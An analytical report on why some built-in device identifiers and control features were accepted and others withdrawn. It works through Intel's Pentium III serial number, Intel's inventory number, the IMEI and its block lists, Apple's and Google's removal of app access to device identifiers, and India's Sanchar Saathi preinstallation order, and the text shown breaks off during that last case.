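# Why Some Device Identifiers and Built-In Controls Were Accepted and Others Withdrawn

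## Identifiers, control features and the five factors compared

Manufacturers often build in functions that keep working after a product is sold. Some identify the product, as a serial number in a processor does. Others limit what it can do, or let someone lock or locate it remotely. Governments have asked for several of these functions. Buyers have tolerated some for decades, while others have disappeared within months, and it is hard to predict whether a new one will last.

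In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would contain a unique serial number, and privacy activists began a boycott, according to *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000). About 16 months after the announcement, the company confirmed that its next processor would not have one, according to *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (The Register, 2000). Every mobile phone also carries a unique number, the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), but few people object to it. The requirement appears in *TAC Allocation and IMEI Training Guide Programming Rules* (2018) from GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators.

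Both numbers are unique and built into hardware that people buy, so uniqueness alone cannot explain why one was withdrawn and the other kept. Five factors are more likely explanations: secrecy, who has control, whether the owner has to switch the feature on, the purpose its sponsors gave, and whether buyers could get a similar product without it.

### Identifiers and control features

A device identifier is a number or mark that singles out one unit of a product. It can be fixed in the product or in its output; a printer, for example, can leave a mark of the machine on the page. An identifier must be unique to be useful. *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes this point about phones.

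An identifier on its own has few uses, and they reveal little about what the owner does with the device. A repair shop that has the device can check its number against a warranty, the police can match a recovered laptop to a theft report, and a company can count its machines.

The privacy risks change once a device sends its number out and several parties keep records of it. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, 2013), a guide for engineers who design internet standards, distinguishes correlation from identification. Correlation is combining separate pieces of information about one person. If a device sends the same ID in every exchange, whoever receives those exchanges can link them over time. Identification is linking information to a particular individual. Correlation can lead to identification, since a website that never asks for names can learn its visitors' names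 by matching its logs against those of a site that does. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) explained the concern about Intel's number by comparing it with cookies, the small files that websites leave on a computer. One site's cookie means nothing to another site, whereas a number in the processor would be the same for all of them.

An identifier becomes a control feature when someone keeps a list of identifiers and can refuse service based on it. If a phone company checks each handset's number against a list of blocked numbers before connecting it, the company can cut off a phone by adding its number to the list, without changing anything inside the phone. GSMA includes blocking among the uses of the IMEI, along with warranty and theft checks. Software suppliers could do something similar, as Brian Gladman, adviser to a British civil liberties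 group, pointed out during the dispute over Intel's number. His *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999) described programs that would run only on one particular processor, so a customer who replaced the computer might find that lawfully bought software had stopped working.

A control feature is usually a built-in function that can limit, lock, locate or disable a product. It can work without any records or connection. For example, a firmware lock (a restriction in the product's built-in software) can reject a spare part under a rule the maker set at the factory, but it cannot respond to events. A network connection lets someone choose when the function operates. Choosing which device it affects usually requires an identifier as well, because otherwise a shutdown command affects every device that receives it. A kill switch (a function that makes a device unusable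 remotely) therefore tends to need some kind of serial number if it is meant to disable only one stolen phone.

In a dispute over an identifier, the sponsor may be defending the number itself while critics worry about databases and networks that somebody might attach to it later.

Critics also like the word backdoor, which in its ordinary sense is a way into a system that its owner does not know of or cannot close. Attempts at something tighter have not settled the matter. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, found that researchers and the media both use the term casually, without a rigorous definition, and supplied one of their own. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed three questions, each of which needs a yes:

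- Does the mechanism subvert the purposes that its maker disclosed to the owner?
- Is it active without the owner's consent?
- Is it under the control of an undisclosed actor?

One of his examples is a router that accepts a hidden maintenance password alongside the ones its administrator created. A programming error that hackers exploit does not qualify, because nobody intended it.

By Zdziarski's strict test, a government access function would not be a backdoor if its purpose and users were public, even if the owner had not consented to it. In the ordinary sense it would be one if the owner could not turn it off. The ordinary sense suits a history of public disputes better. Zdziarski notes that in 2016, when the FBI sought a court order to make Apple bypass its own security, both sides used "backdoor" for a demand that was publicly known.

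### Four outcomes

A feature can end up accepted, tolerated, modified or withdrawn. The first question is whether manufacturers still ship it. If they have removed it or abandoned plans for it, it counts as withdrawn, even if older units still have it. Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reported that Intel left its processor serial number in the Pentium III, but the feature still counts as withdrawn.

A feature that is still shipping counts as modified if its sponsor changed it after people objected. An unchanged feature counts as tolerated if it stays in use despite serious opposition (a boycott, a lawsuit, a bill against it, a purchasing ban) or because most owners have never heard of it. It counts as accepted if it is in use without serious opposition and owners could easily have known about it.

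"Accepted" and "tolerated" are the hardest outcomes to tell apart, because silence from owners is consistent with both. Cooper observes that awareness and consent may change how threatening a person finds a practice, which suggests looking at what owners did after the press wrote about a feature. If the press never wrote about it, "tolerated" seems the safer label. The label also depends on the date, because a feature can be tolerated for ten years and then withdrawn within a month of someone publishing an account of it.

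### Tests for the five factors

| Factor | Yes-or-no test | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | When the product went on sale, did the sponsor tell buyers that the feature exists? How it works? Who uses it? (three answers) | Owners may resent what they discover for themselves |
| Control | Can anyone but the owner use the feature without the owner's agreement? | An outsider's interests may differ from the owner's |
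| Opt-in | Is the feature off until the owner turns it on? | Owners who chose a feature have less to object to |
| Stated purpose | Does the purpose that the sponsor gave in public promise the owner a benefit? | Owners may accept a risk in return for something |
| Buyer alternatives | Could a buyer realistically get a comparable product without the feature? | Buyers who can leave have a threat to make |

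This comparison assesses secrecy separately for a feature's existence, design and use, because a feature can be open in one respect and secret in another. For example, a government may announce an access function but classify its design, or a manufacturer may publish the format of an identifying number without disclosing which agencies request it. A single answer would not show which kind of secrecy caused problems.

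Secrecy can also either hurt or help a feature's chances of lasting. Cooper warns that collecting and using data in secret tends to violate people's expectations and may create incentives for misuse. This should hurt a secret feature's chances. But people do not campaign against a feature they have not heard of, so one that has lasted fifteen years may have survived only because it was hidden.

Owner control means that only the person or firm that owns the device can trigger, reverse or switch off the feature. Third-party control means that a maker, a government or another outsider can use it without the owner's agreement. Using a plain identifier means reading it. Gladman thought control was the most important factor. In his view, the quarrel over the benefits and risks of Intel's number largely missed the point, which was who got to decide whether to accept them. His organisation objected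 to Intel making that decision on behalf of the computers' owners, not to a processor serial number in principle.

Split ownership and software updates are recurring complications. When ownership is split, as with an office laptop, Zdziarski treats whoever has the authority to control access to the machine as its owner. An employer that locks its own laptops is therefore exercising owner control, whatever the employee thinks. With software updates, a maker can add third-party control years after the sale. Zdziarski holds that a maker who does this without telling the user has broken the understanding on which the user's consent rested. In this comparison, a function added by an update counts as a new feature, and all five tests apply to it afresh.

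A feature passes the opt-in test if it is off when the product reaches the buyer and stays off until the owner turns it on. Opt-out features, which are on until the owner turns them off, get a "no", and so do features with no switch. This is slightly unfair to opt-out features, since a buyer who reads the manual can at least turn them off. The switch must also hold its setting, so a feature that comes back on whenever the machine restarts is opt-out at best. This was an early complaint about Intel's number.

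The stated purpose is the use that sponsors gave in public when they introduced the feature. It excludes their private hopes and other uses the feature might have, which can be very different. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, for example, complained in *Intel's Processor ID* that Intel had ruled out the only good use he saw for a processor number, which was tracing stolen chips.

Features also come to be used for purposes beyond the stated one, which is usually called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The plain definition also covers changes that everyone notices, such as a law that openly gives the police access to a register built for warranty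 claims. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects to treating function creep as an exception, arguing that the capacity to take on new functions is a core property of algorithmic systems. If that is right, most cases will involve some function creep, so finding it in one does little to explain why its outcome differed from the others. The cases may differ in whether owners could foresee it and whether anyone had promised them it would not happen.

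Buyer alternatives are comparable products that lack the feature and that a buyer can realistically obtain. A phone without an IMEI does not count because the IMEI rule covers every maker. A rival product at five times the price does not count either. Availability can depend on the buyer, since a government, unlike a household, can pay to develop a domestic substitute. The relevant buyers are the ones whose refusal to buy would have hurt the seller.

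### What a small set of cases can show

The cases run from the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted from 1993, to the 2026 location checks on exported AI chips. The others are Intel's processor serial number, the IMEI, tracking dots in laser printers, smartphone kill switches, manufacturers' locks on products ranging from coffee machines to trains, and China's suspicion of an Nvidia chip. Each case had to be well documented, have a known outcome (provisional for the most recent cases), and add some variety on the five factors. Seawright and Gerring's *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* explains that random selection would not help with so few cases, and discusses deliberately choosing diverse cases as one alternative.

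The table above follows the advice of George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, to ask the same standard questions of every case. They also warn against choosing cases because ample data exist, which is a risk of requiring good documentation. Features that caused public disputes are better documented than those nobody contested, and undiscovered features are not documented at all. Withdrawn features are therefore probably over-represented, and the proportion of withdrawals among these cases does not indicate the proportion among built-in features in general.

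The cases can refute simple rules. As Levy (2008) explains in *Case Studies*, a single feature that sponsors withdrew without a given factor being present counts against the claim that the factor is necessary for withdrawal, and a single feature still in use despite the factor counts against the claim that it is sufficient. The IMEI refutes the idea that buyers will always reject a unique number in their hardware. Levy adds that measurement error must be low, and by refutation he means a large drop in confidence rather than strict disproof. Both qualifications apply to these cases because "serious opposition" and "realistically" are matters of judgment, and a borderline answer on either could determine whether a rule is refuted.

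The effect of each factor can't be measured separately here. Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, says that it is often neither possible nor desirable to estimate average causal effects from a few cases. Five yes-or-no factors allow 32 combinations, even with secrecy reduced to a single answer, so a dozen cases would leave at least 20 combinations without an example. The factors may also matter only in combination. For instance, third-party control might provoke buyers only where they can go elsewhere, in which case neither factor would look decisive by itself. Bennett instead proposes a narrower claim about cases that share a particular combination of factors, backed by evidence of how the outcome came about in each.

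The cases are also not independent, because sponsors and critics remember earlier disputes. An outcome in one decade can change how people receive a similar feature in the next. When Intel announced its processor serial number, Schneier compared the situation to the one the government had created with the Clipper chip.

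## Intel's processor serial number, 1999 to 2000

Intel announced the Pentium III's serial number on January 20, 1999, about five weeks before the processor went on sale. Over the next two months, debate repeatedly focused on the "off" setting, which did not persist after a restart.

### How software read the number

The number was 96 bits long, and Intel programmed it into each chip during manufacture. Intel explained how to read it in an application note for programmers, *Intel Processor Serial Number* (1999). The top 32 bits gave the processor's type, family, model and revision, so every chip of the same version shared them. The other 64 bits identified the individual chip. Programs read both parts by running CPUID, an instruction that software already used to identify the type of processor.

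Software switched the number off by setting a bit in one of the chip's control registers. The bit stayed set until the processor reset, which normally meant restarting the machine. This stopped a program from quietly switching the number back on, but the number was readable again at every start until software switched it off. Intel addressed this with a Windows control utility that ran at startup and applied the owner's choice.

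A website could not read the number directly. According to the readme file that Intel (1999) supplied with the utility, a site first had to get the visitor to download a program, and almost all browsers warned users before a download. If the visitor accepted, the program could read the number and send it back. The ACLU, drawing on a Washington Post report, had described computers that would "automatically pump out" the number whenever they were online. That overstated the risk, although a visitor who accepted the download would have been just as exposed.

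### What the number was for

Intel promoted the serial number mainly for online commerce and for tracking company computers. Gladman thought it would help firms with many PCs manage them more easily, but he found it hard to see large gains for commerce. Owners could allow payments only from their own PC, which would add a layer of protection to a name and password, but the check would depend on software running on an insecure machine.

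Schneier compared the scheme to a national ID card that merchants may not look at, so they have to accept whatever number the customer reads out. A modified operating system could intercept a website's request for the serial number and return a false one, and the website would have no way of knowing. *Identify the user, not the processor* (1999), a column in the trade weekly Network World, argued that the chip was the wrong thing to identify, because people share computers and move between them, and a shop needs to know who is buying. The version that IT World Canada ran suggested cheap smart cards and readers, which users could plug in only when they wanted to identify themselves.

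Intel itself told programmers to make further checks before assuming that the serial number was unique, because a chip running outside its recommended specification might report a wrong or duplicate number.

The number may have been best suited to preventing fraud and theft. Gladman thought it could be of considerable value in tracing stolen processors and exposing dealers who sold slow chips as fast ones, but he understood, as Schneier did, that Intel was not pursuing this. Yet Intel may have created the number to prevent fraud. The Register's *Intel the Chipzilla just naive about PSN* (1999) cited an unnamed insider who said it arose from Intel's worries about people re-marking chips. The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips* cited another unnamed source, a chip designer, who said that the company's current Pentium II, Celeron and Xeon processors already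 had serial numbers. If these accounts are right, Intel took an existing anti-fraud measure and then looked for reasons customers might want it, which would help explain why it offered owners so little.

### The campaign and the "off" setting

According to Tech Monitor, three privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Junkbusters and Privacy International, organized a boycott within four hours of the announcement. On January 22, Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Intel to reconsider. The groups publicly called for the boycott on January 25, with a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside".

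Intel changed its plan the same day. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that users would now have to turn the number on, rather than remember to turn it off. The organizers called this better but continued the boycott. On January 28 the ACLU and three other groups wrote to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, asking him to reconsider the plan. The boycott's organizers met Intel executives for two hours that day and came away unsatisfied. They wanted the company to disable the number altogether, in the Pentium III and in later chips. The Newtown Bee reported that Steve May, a Republican state representative in Arizona, planned a bill to ban the sale of the processor there.

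The new default was weaker than it sounded because Intel made the processors but other companies built the computers. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) described the dispute that began in mid-February, when Intel said that many makers of consumer PCs were shipping the utility set to "off" but that for corporate users it was not an issue. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, called the earlier promise "a piece of sleight of hand", since Intel had never controlled the setting. Intel replied that every PC maker would have the utility, on the hard disk or on a CD. Intel conceded in its own readme that the number was on until someone installed the utility.

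Gladman also found that any installed program set to run at Windows startup could read the number before the utility switched it off, whatever the owner had chosen. The BIOS, the built-in program a PC runs before loading Windows, could have switched the number off earlier, but Intel recommended that the BIOS leave it on and that the utility switch it off once Windows was starting. Gladman expected the utility to deter ethical software suppliers and almost nobody else. A BIOS setting would be much harder to get around, but PC makers did not have to offer one, and Computerworld New Zealand reported that only some had agreed to do so.

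In late February the German computer magazine *c't* went further and claimed that software could turn the number back on without the owner restarting the computer. Its processor expert, Andreas Stiller, had worked out a method that used the chip's "deep sleep" mode. Waking from that mode could reset the processor and so clear the "off" bit. An Intel spokesman replied that the utility checked the number's status every 15 seconds and would switch it off again. He also said that the magazine had shown the method to work only in theory. Both statements may well be true, but a program needs only one instruction to read the number and could do so between checks.

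The Pentium III went on sale on February 26. Around then, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt shipments because, they said, Intel had sold the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. Tech Monitor reported that the commission had indicated it would consider the complaint seriously. Intel continued shipping the processor. IBM said it would disable the number in the BIOS of its machines.

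On March 10, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Montreal company about to sell privacy software, confirmed doubts about the utility by putting up a web page with a small program that bypassed it. The program copied the serial number into a cookie while the utility still showed the number as off. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but Pentium III owners could check it on their own computers. According to InternetNews' *Zero Knowledge Systems*, Intel called the site a distributor of malicious code and got antivirus companies to flag it, and the privacy holes were still open that autumn.

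### Was the number harmless?

Part of the trade press thought the fuss was overdone. In 1999 The Register attributed the affair to a public-relations blunder, with no conspiracy behind it. A year later it still held that the number had never threatened privacy, although Intel had handled it extremely badly. There is a reasonable case for this view. A site could read the number only through a downloaded program, and browsers normally warned about such programs. Intel also promised not to record which customers had which numbers, in a list of questions and answers reproduced in *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999). And a hostile program already running on someone's PC could do worse things than read a serial number.

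In their letter to Barrett, the ACLU and its allies made an argument that did not depend on a hostile program. They said the danger existed "whether the default is on or off", because websites might come to expect the number, or require it, before letting people shop or communicate. An owner who had to switch the number on to use a bank's site would have no real choice. Such a rule would have been easy to enforce, because even with the serial number off, a program could still read the processor's model, recognize a Pentium III and refuse to continue.

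As far as the record shows, sites never required the number. This somewhat supports the trade press's position, but less than it seems to, because the protests had already made "off" the normal setting on consumer PCs. A site that required the number would have turned away most of its visitors. Gladman's objection was about who should decide, so it holds whether or not sites required the number.

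### Why Intel dropped it

On April 27, 2000, McCullagh reported in Wired that Intel's next processor, code-named Willamette, would have no serial number. An unnamed Intel insider told him this was because the gains from the planned security features were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep" they would bring. A management committee reportedly made the decision after hearing from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the features. Willamette would also lack hardware support for digital certificates, a feature banks would have liked.

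Intel's official explanation was different. When Intel confirmed the decision, a spokesman for Intel UK told The Register that newer technologies were better suited to security and asset management, and pointed to the work of an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. Intel denied that pressure from privacy groups had played a part.

The insider's version is more convincing, though it rests on one anonymous source. The Register pointed out that the replacements an Intel insider listed, such as smart cards and digital signatures, had all existed before 1999. A paper praising the serial number had been on Intel's website ten days earlier, which does not suggest a long-planned move to something better. When The Register pressed him, the spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity" around serial numbers.

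Weak software support is a more serious rival explanation. Another Intel spokesman said the security industry "just wasn't" interested enough to pick the feature up. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Around the launch, American Banker's *Electronic Commerce* had listed half a dozen security vendors with plans for it. Brokat, a German payments company, had demonstrated the approval of a $2 million wire transfer that depended on a registered serial number. But these were announcements, and some came from firms with an interest in pleasing Intel. Microsoft's remark suggests little came of them, although it is hard to believe that nobody used the number.

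The two explanations are hard to separate because the protest probably helped to cause the weak support. Software firms had little reason to build on a number that most consumer PCs would not supply and that newspapers associated with Big Brother. But the number might have failed anyway, since Schneier's criticism that a remote site could not trust it would have applied even if it had been switched on in every Pentium III. The insider weighed a small gain against a bad name, and it seems likely that neither alone would have led Intel to withdraw the number. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* described the number as part of a plan to establish each machine's identity in 1999 and add further security features in 2000. Intel was therefore giving up the first stage of a larger program, and it might have defended that stage harder if customers had been using the number.

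Lost sales do not seem to have forced the decision. Buffalo News (1999) reported in mid-March, citing a company official, that the Pentium III was selling slightly ahead of Intel's forecasts. It noted that most PC buyers were businesses, which cared less about privacy and more about network security.

Buyers who did object had few alternatives. Intel made about 85 percent of the world's computer processors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips*, and the FTC alleged in a separate antitrust case, later settled, that the company had monopoly power in general-purpose microprocessors. The main alternative was AMD, whose compatible processors had no such number. AMD became a stronger rival in the second half of 1999, when its Athlon began to compete with the Pentium III on speed. By the time Intel's committee met, dissatisfied customers had a better option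 than in January 1999, so a bad reputation could have lost Intel more sales. But neither McCullagh's source nor Intel's spokesmen mentioned AMD, so its influence on the decision is a guess.

Buyers could also keep the Pentium III and disable its serial number, because by May 1999 motherboard makers had quickly added a BIOS setting for this (Shimpi, 1999, *Intel Pentium III 550*). The setting probably weakened the boycott, and it meant that software could rely on the serial number on even fewer machines.

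### The inventory number in server processors

Intel later gave some of its processors another unique number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN). Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)*, part of its manual for software developers, lists it for the Xeon E5 v2, a family of server chips from 2013. The number is off by default, and trying to read it while it is off produces an error. Under Intel's instructions, the BIOS should let the user opt in through a menu. A privileged inventory program then reads the number, switches it off again and locks the setting. Only the operating system's kernel can run the instruction that reads the number, so a web page could not get it by tricking a visitor into running a small program, as Zero-Knowledge's page did with the earlier serial number.

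Whether the number is turned on depends on the server's firmware and operating system. In *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates*, Linux code posted for review in January 2022 by Intel engineer Tony Luck, Linux checks the setting when it starts (Luck, 2022). If the number is off, Linux tries to turn it on unless the firmware has locked it off. The same code covers AMD's processors, which have an almost identical feature. On machines whose makers follow Intel's advice, such as the servers that Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* describes, the owner has to choose "PPIN Opt-in" in the setup menu. The feature would fail a strict opt-in test on a server whose firmware leaves the setting unlocked, because Linux tries to turn the number on without the owner choosing it.

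Until then Linux had shown the number only in reports of hardware errors. Luck wanted to let administrators look it up at any time, because large operators needed it to keep track of their processors. He acknowledged "several privacy concerns" about unique identifiers and offered reassurances, among them that only server processors had the number enabled. Borislav Petkov, who reviewed the code, was not satisfied with most of these. He replied that the limit to servers could easily change and that Linux should not rely on the BIOS for protection (Petkov 2022, *x86/sysfs*). He did accept the argument that the administrator could already read the number by other means. Linux has offered the lookup since version 5.18, to administrators only.

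This number drew far less protest than the 1999 serial number, for at least two plausible reasons. First, it reveals very little to outsiders. Whoever administers the server can read the number and usually switch it off, and companies with thousands of servers want to be able to identify a faulty part. Second, business buyers had been fairly relaxed about such numbers before. Sun Microsystems was already putting serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors in 1999, but the boycott targeted only Intel.

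The other reason is that hardly anyone outside the industry heard about the inventory number. Intel introduced the Pentium III's number as a selling point for a chip it planned to spend more than $300 million advertising, but documented the inventory number in a table of registers. A retrospective blog post, *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999*, complains that Intel brought back a largely equivalent feature "with little public notice". The post is right about the publicity but overstates the similarity, because the two numbers differ in who can read them.

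For servers, access probably matters more than obscurity. Server owners could easily have learned about the number from setup menus and manuals, and they use it, so it counts as accepted. The case is less clear for ordinary PCs. Luck wrote that some desktop and laptop processors may also contain the number, for PC makers' stock control, and that the firmware on finished products locks it off. Owners of those machines rely on that setting, though most of them have never heard of it.

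## The IMEI, the number that identifies every mobile phone

Few people outside data centers have heard of Intel's inventory number, but anyone with a mobile phone can look up the phone's IMEI in seconds. Phones already had these numbers when Intel announced the Pentium III's serial number. The IMEI has met little resistance, even though the owner cannot switch it off and changing it is a crime in some countries.

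### The number and when a phone sends it

An IMEI has 15 digits. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, defines its parts in *International Mobile Station Equipment Identity, Software Version Number and Permanent Equipment Identifier*. The first eight digits are a model code issued by GSMA. The next six are a serial number that the manufacturer assigns in sequence, so one model code covers at most a million phones. The last is a check digit, calculated from the other fourteen, which catches copying errors when, for example, a customer reports a stolen phone to an operator. Phones do not transmit the check digit.

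The IMEI identifies the handset, and operators use a separate subscriber number for billing. ETSI's *International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (2022), the European edition of the 3GPP document on the IMEI's purpose, explains that operators also need to know which equipment is on the network, regardless of whose subscription it is using. They need this mainly so that they can act against stolen phones and phones that a network cannot tolerate for technical reasons.

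According to 3GPP's *Permanent identifiers*, a 5G network can request a phone's IMEI at any time, and the phone sends it. The phone sends the number without a request only when it registers for emergency service and has no usable subscriber identity. The 4G security standard, also published by ETSI, treats the IMEI as private and, except in emergencies, forbids the phone to send it until the connection has security in place. But each operator decides whether to encrypt this part of the traffic, so on some networks the number may still be sent unencrypted.

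### How operators block a phone

Operators can check a phone's IMEI and refuse the phone if it is blocked. The standard describes lists of allowed, prohibited and tracked equipment for this check, and each operator decides how to use them. A phone on the prohibited list loses any call in progress and can then make only emergency calls. The check must never interrupt an emergency call.

A thief could get around one network's block by taking the phone to another, so GSMA runs a shared Block List. GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026) allows operators, manufacturers, insurers and companies that manage stocks of devices to add phones. Only operators that commit to checking and blocking phones continually may download the list, and they receive regular files of changes to update their own databases. Some operators can report phones but lack the means to block them.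 A blocked phone still works over Wi-Fi, which is one reason for the later interest in locking stolen phones remotely.

The thief can also change the number. This was once fairly trivial, according to Police Professional's *We've got your number*, which would have made the British campaign slogan "stolen mobiles don't work" untrue. Home Office research published in January 2002 found that phones were involved in 28 percent of robberies, up from 8 percent three years earlier. That July, Parliament passed the *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002*, which made it an offence to change a phone's identifier or interfere with its operation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. From October it was an offence to possess or supply reprogramming equipment for unlawful use.

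The explanatory notes to the Act state that only the manufacturer and its authorized agents have a legitimate reason to alter an IMEI. Owners therefore may not change the numbers on their own phones. ICT Policy Africa's *Electronic Communications Act, 2008* (2008) reproduces a Ghanaian law that creates the same offence and exempts the manufacturer and anyone with its written consent.

These laws did not make the number reliable. The 3GPP standard requires manufacturers to make the IMEI resistant to tampering, but for GSM phones the requirement applies only to models approved after June 1, 2002. In 2020 the ITU still described weaknesses that let people reprogram IMEIs without authorization.

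### Objections: blocked owners and tracked phones

Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen phone second-hand may lose service when the theft report reaches the Block List. India's telecoms department has warned that such buyers lose money and can become accessories to a crime. Buyers can look a phone up first on sites such as Stolen Phone Checker, but a green result means only that nobody had flagged the phone at the time of the search.

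Copied IMEIs are harder to deal with, because if a thief gives a stolen phone the IMEI of a legitimate one, blocking that number could disconnect both phones. GSMA's files can mark an IMEI as a known or suspected duplicate, but only one of the two file formats includes this field, and each operator chooses which format it receives.

Contributors may also flag phones for reasons other than loss or theft, such as a fault. GSMA advertises to them that only the organization that flagged a phone can remove the flag. If an insurer flags a phone by mistake, the owner therefore depends on the insurer to correct it. It is unclear how many people this affects.

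The IMEI stays the same when a phone's owner changes SIM cards, which makes blocking work. The surveillance objection is that it also lets an operator follow one phone through several subscriptions. According to GSMA's best-practice guide, the call records that operators keep for lost and stolen phones include the IMEI. Older GSMA rules, *SG.18 v6.0*, defined a "grey list" of phones that operators must monitor. The 2026 rules define only the Block List and a list of valid model codes, but the 3GPP standard still lets operators track listed phones "for evaluation or other purposes", which is open-ended wording.

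I expect this to worry most owners less than one might think, because the operator already knows who pays the bill and roughly where the phone is. The IMEI matters most to people who change SIM cards to avoid being tracked. They have a real grievance, but they are a small group and unlikely to organize a boycott.

### Why so few people objected

The IMEI does badly on two of this report's five factors, because outsiders can use it without the owner's agreement and it is not opt-in. It does well on secrecy, because owners can find the number on the packaging, in the phone's settings or by dialing *#06#, and the standards describing its use are public. It counts as "accepted", although most owners have probably never thought about it.

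One likely reason owners accepted the IMEI is that they share its purpose of making a stolen phone worthless to the thief. Intel's serial number never offered owners that benefit.

The IMEI may also have been accepted partly because only the network could read it when phones could do little except make calls. That cannot explain the whole period, because apps could read it too for much of the smartphone era, and there was still no campaign against it.

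The third is that buyers have no alternative. Every device that connects to a cellular network has an IMEI or an equivalent, and a Wi-Fi tablet is a poor substitute for a phone. Buyers could not avoid the number by boycotting Nokia, as privacy groups tried to do with Intel, because rivals' phones had the same kind of number. This helps explain why there was no boycott, but buyers could still have resented the number rather than approved of it. Having no alternative also does not always prevent protest, since people in India protested in 2025 against something that every phone would have had.

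The shared purpose seems the best of the three explanations, and it helps that the operator learns little about most customers that it does not already know.

### Apple and Google cut off apps

Phones had other permanent numbers, such as the iPhone's unique device identifier (UDID), a string of 40 characters that any app could read. *How to Replace the UDID* (2011), a post for developers, described how they used it to measure app usage and create accounts without asking people to register. If several apps reported to the same advertising network, the network could use the UDID to follow a person from app to app, which is the correlation that Cooper described. Zeman (2013) pointed out in *Apple to Cease Accepting Apps that Access UDIDs* that the number could also be traced to a person's name.

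Apple phased out access over about two years:

- In 2011 it marked the function that returned the UDID as deprecated in iOS 5, meaning that developers should stop using it.
- From March 2012 it was reportedly rejecting some apps over their use of the UDID, while Congress was asking Apple and developers about privacy, according to PocketGamer.biz.
- In September 2012 iOS 6 introduced two replacements, one identifier for each developer's apps and another for advertising.
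- From May 1, 2013 it refused all new apps and updates that accessed the UDID, including those written for older versions of iOS, as NSHipster's *NSUUID / CFUUIDRef / UIDevice -uniqueIdentifier / -identifierForVendor* explained.

Apple's notice to developers, quoted in MacTech (2013), named the replacements to use. It was outside commentators who explained the change as a privacy measure. Apple may also have had commercial reasons for limiting what apps collected. *UDID Replacement APIs in iOS 6* (2012) quotes an earlier Apple complaint that analytics firms were "publishing new data about our new products".

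Google restricted apps' access to the IMEI in Android 10, released in 2019. Before that, an app could read the number if the user granted it permission to read the phone's status. Android Open Source Project's *Device identifiers* explains that Android 10 requires a new permission, available only to apps signed with the platform's own key and to privileged system apps. Ordinary apps lost access, even those written for earlier versions, with a few exceptions such as the default text-messaging app. Android Developers' *Privacy in Android 10* calls the IMEI a "non-resettable" identifier and tells developers to use one that the user can reset. Android Central's *Android 10 features you'll love* attributed the change to companies' use of permanent numbers to track people.

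Android 10 also let apps read the model code alone, which is the first eight digits of the IMEI. DeviceAtlas, a company that identifies device types for websites and apps, had proposed this in 2018. An app can use the code to adapt to the phone's model, but not to identify an individual phone.

Phones kept their IMEIs throughout, and networks continued to read them, so the outcome for app access was "modified". Apple and Google made the change themselves and were not forced into it by phone owners refusing to buy. They could do so because they controlled the software through which apps read the numbers.

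### India's order to install Sanchar Saathi

Sanchar Saathi ("communication partner") is an app and website run by India's Department of Telecommunications. People can use it to check whether a handset's IMEI is genuine or blocked, report a lost phone, or report a suspected fraud. On November 28, 2025, the department privately ordered manufacturers and importers to put the app on phones. Reuters' *India orders smartphone makers to preload state-owned cyber safety app* (2025) made the order public on December 1.

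The Ministry of Communications (2025) described the order in a press release the same day. Every phone made or imported for use in India needed the app. The app had to be visible and accessible when the owner first set up the phone, and its functions could not be "disabled or restricted". For phones already on their way to shops, companies had to try to add the app through a software update. They had 90 days to comply and 120 days to report.

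The ministry's reasons concerned the IMEI. Criminals had copied IMEIs, and a number in use in several places at once was hard to block. People were also reselling stolen or blocked phones in India's large second-hand market.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, accepted that reducing IMEI fraud was on its face a legitimate aim but objected to the means. According to DT Next, the group said the order would turn every smartphone into "a vessel for State-mandated software that the user cannot meaningfully refuse". Opposition politicians also raised fears of surveillance. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, had already criticized the telecom security rules behind the order for their overly broad definitions and scope.

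The government replied that users could delete the app. The Foundation pointed to clause 7(b), which bans disabling or restricting functions. The ministry's summary applies this ban to manufacturers and does not mention deletion by users, so the two positions may be compatible. But Reuters had reported from the order that the app could not be deleted, and a manufacturer trying to comply would have had good reason to block its removal. The government did not publish the order, which would have settled the point. The news site Medianama released the text instead, according to Outlook India's *Sanchar Saathi App Pre-Installation*.

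Three unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by Arab News, that Apple did not plan to comply with India's order to preload smartphones with a state-owned security app and would take its concerns to the government. Ellis-Petersen (2025) reported in *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app* that Google had also made clear it would not comply.

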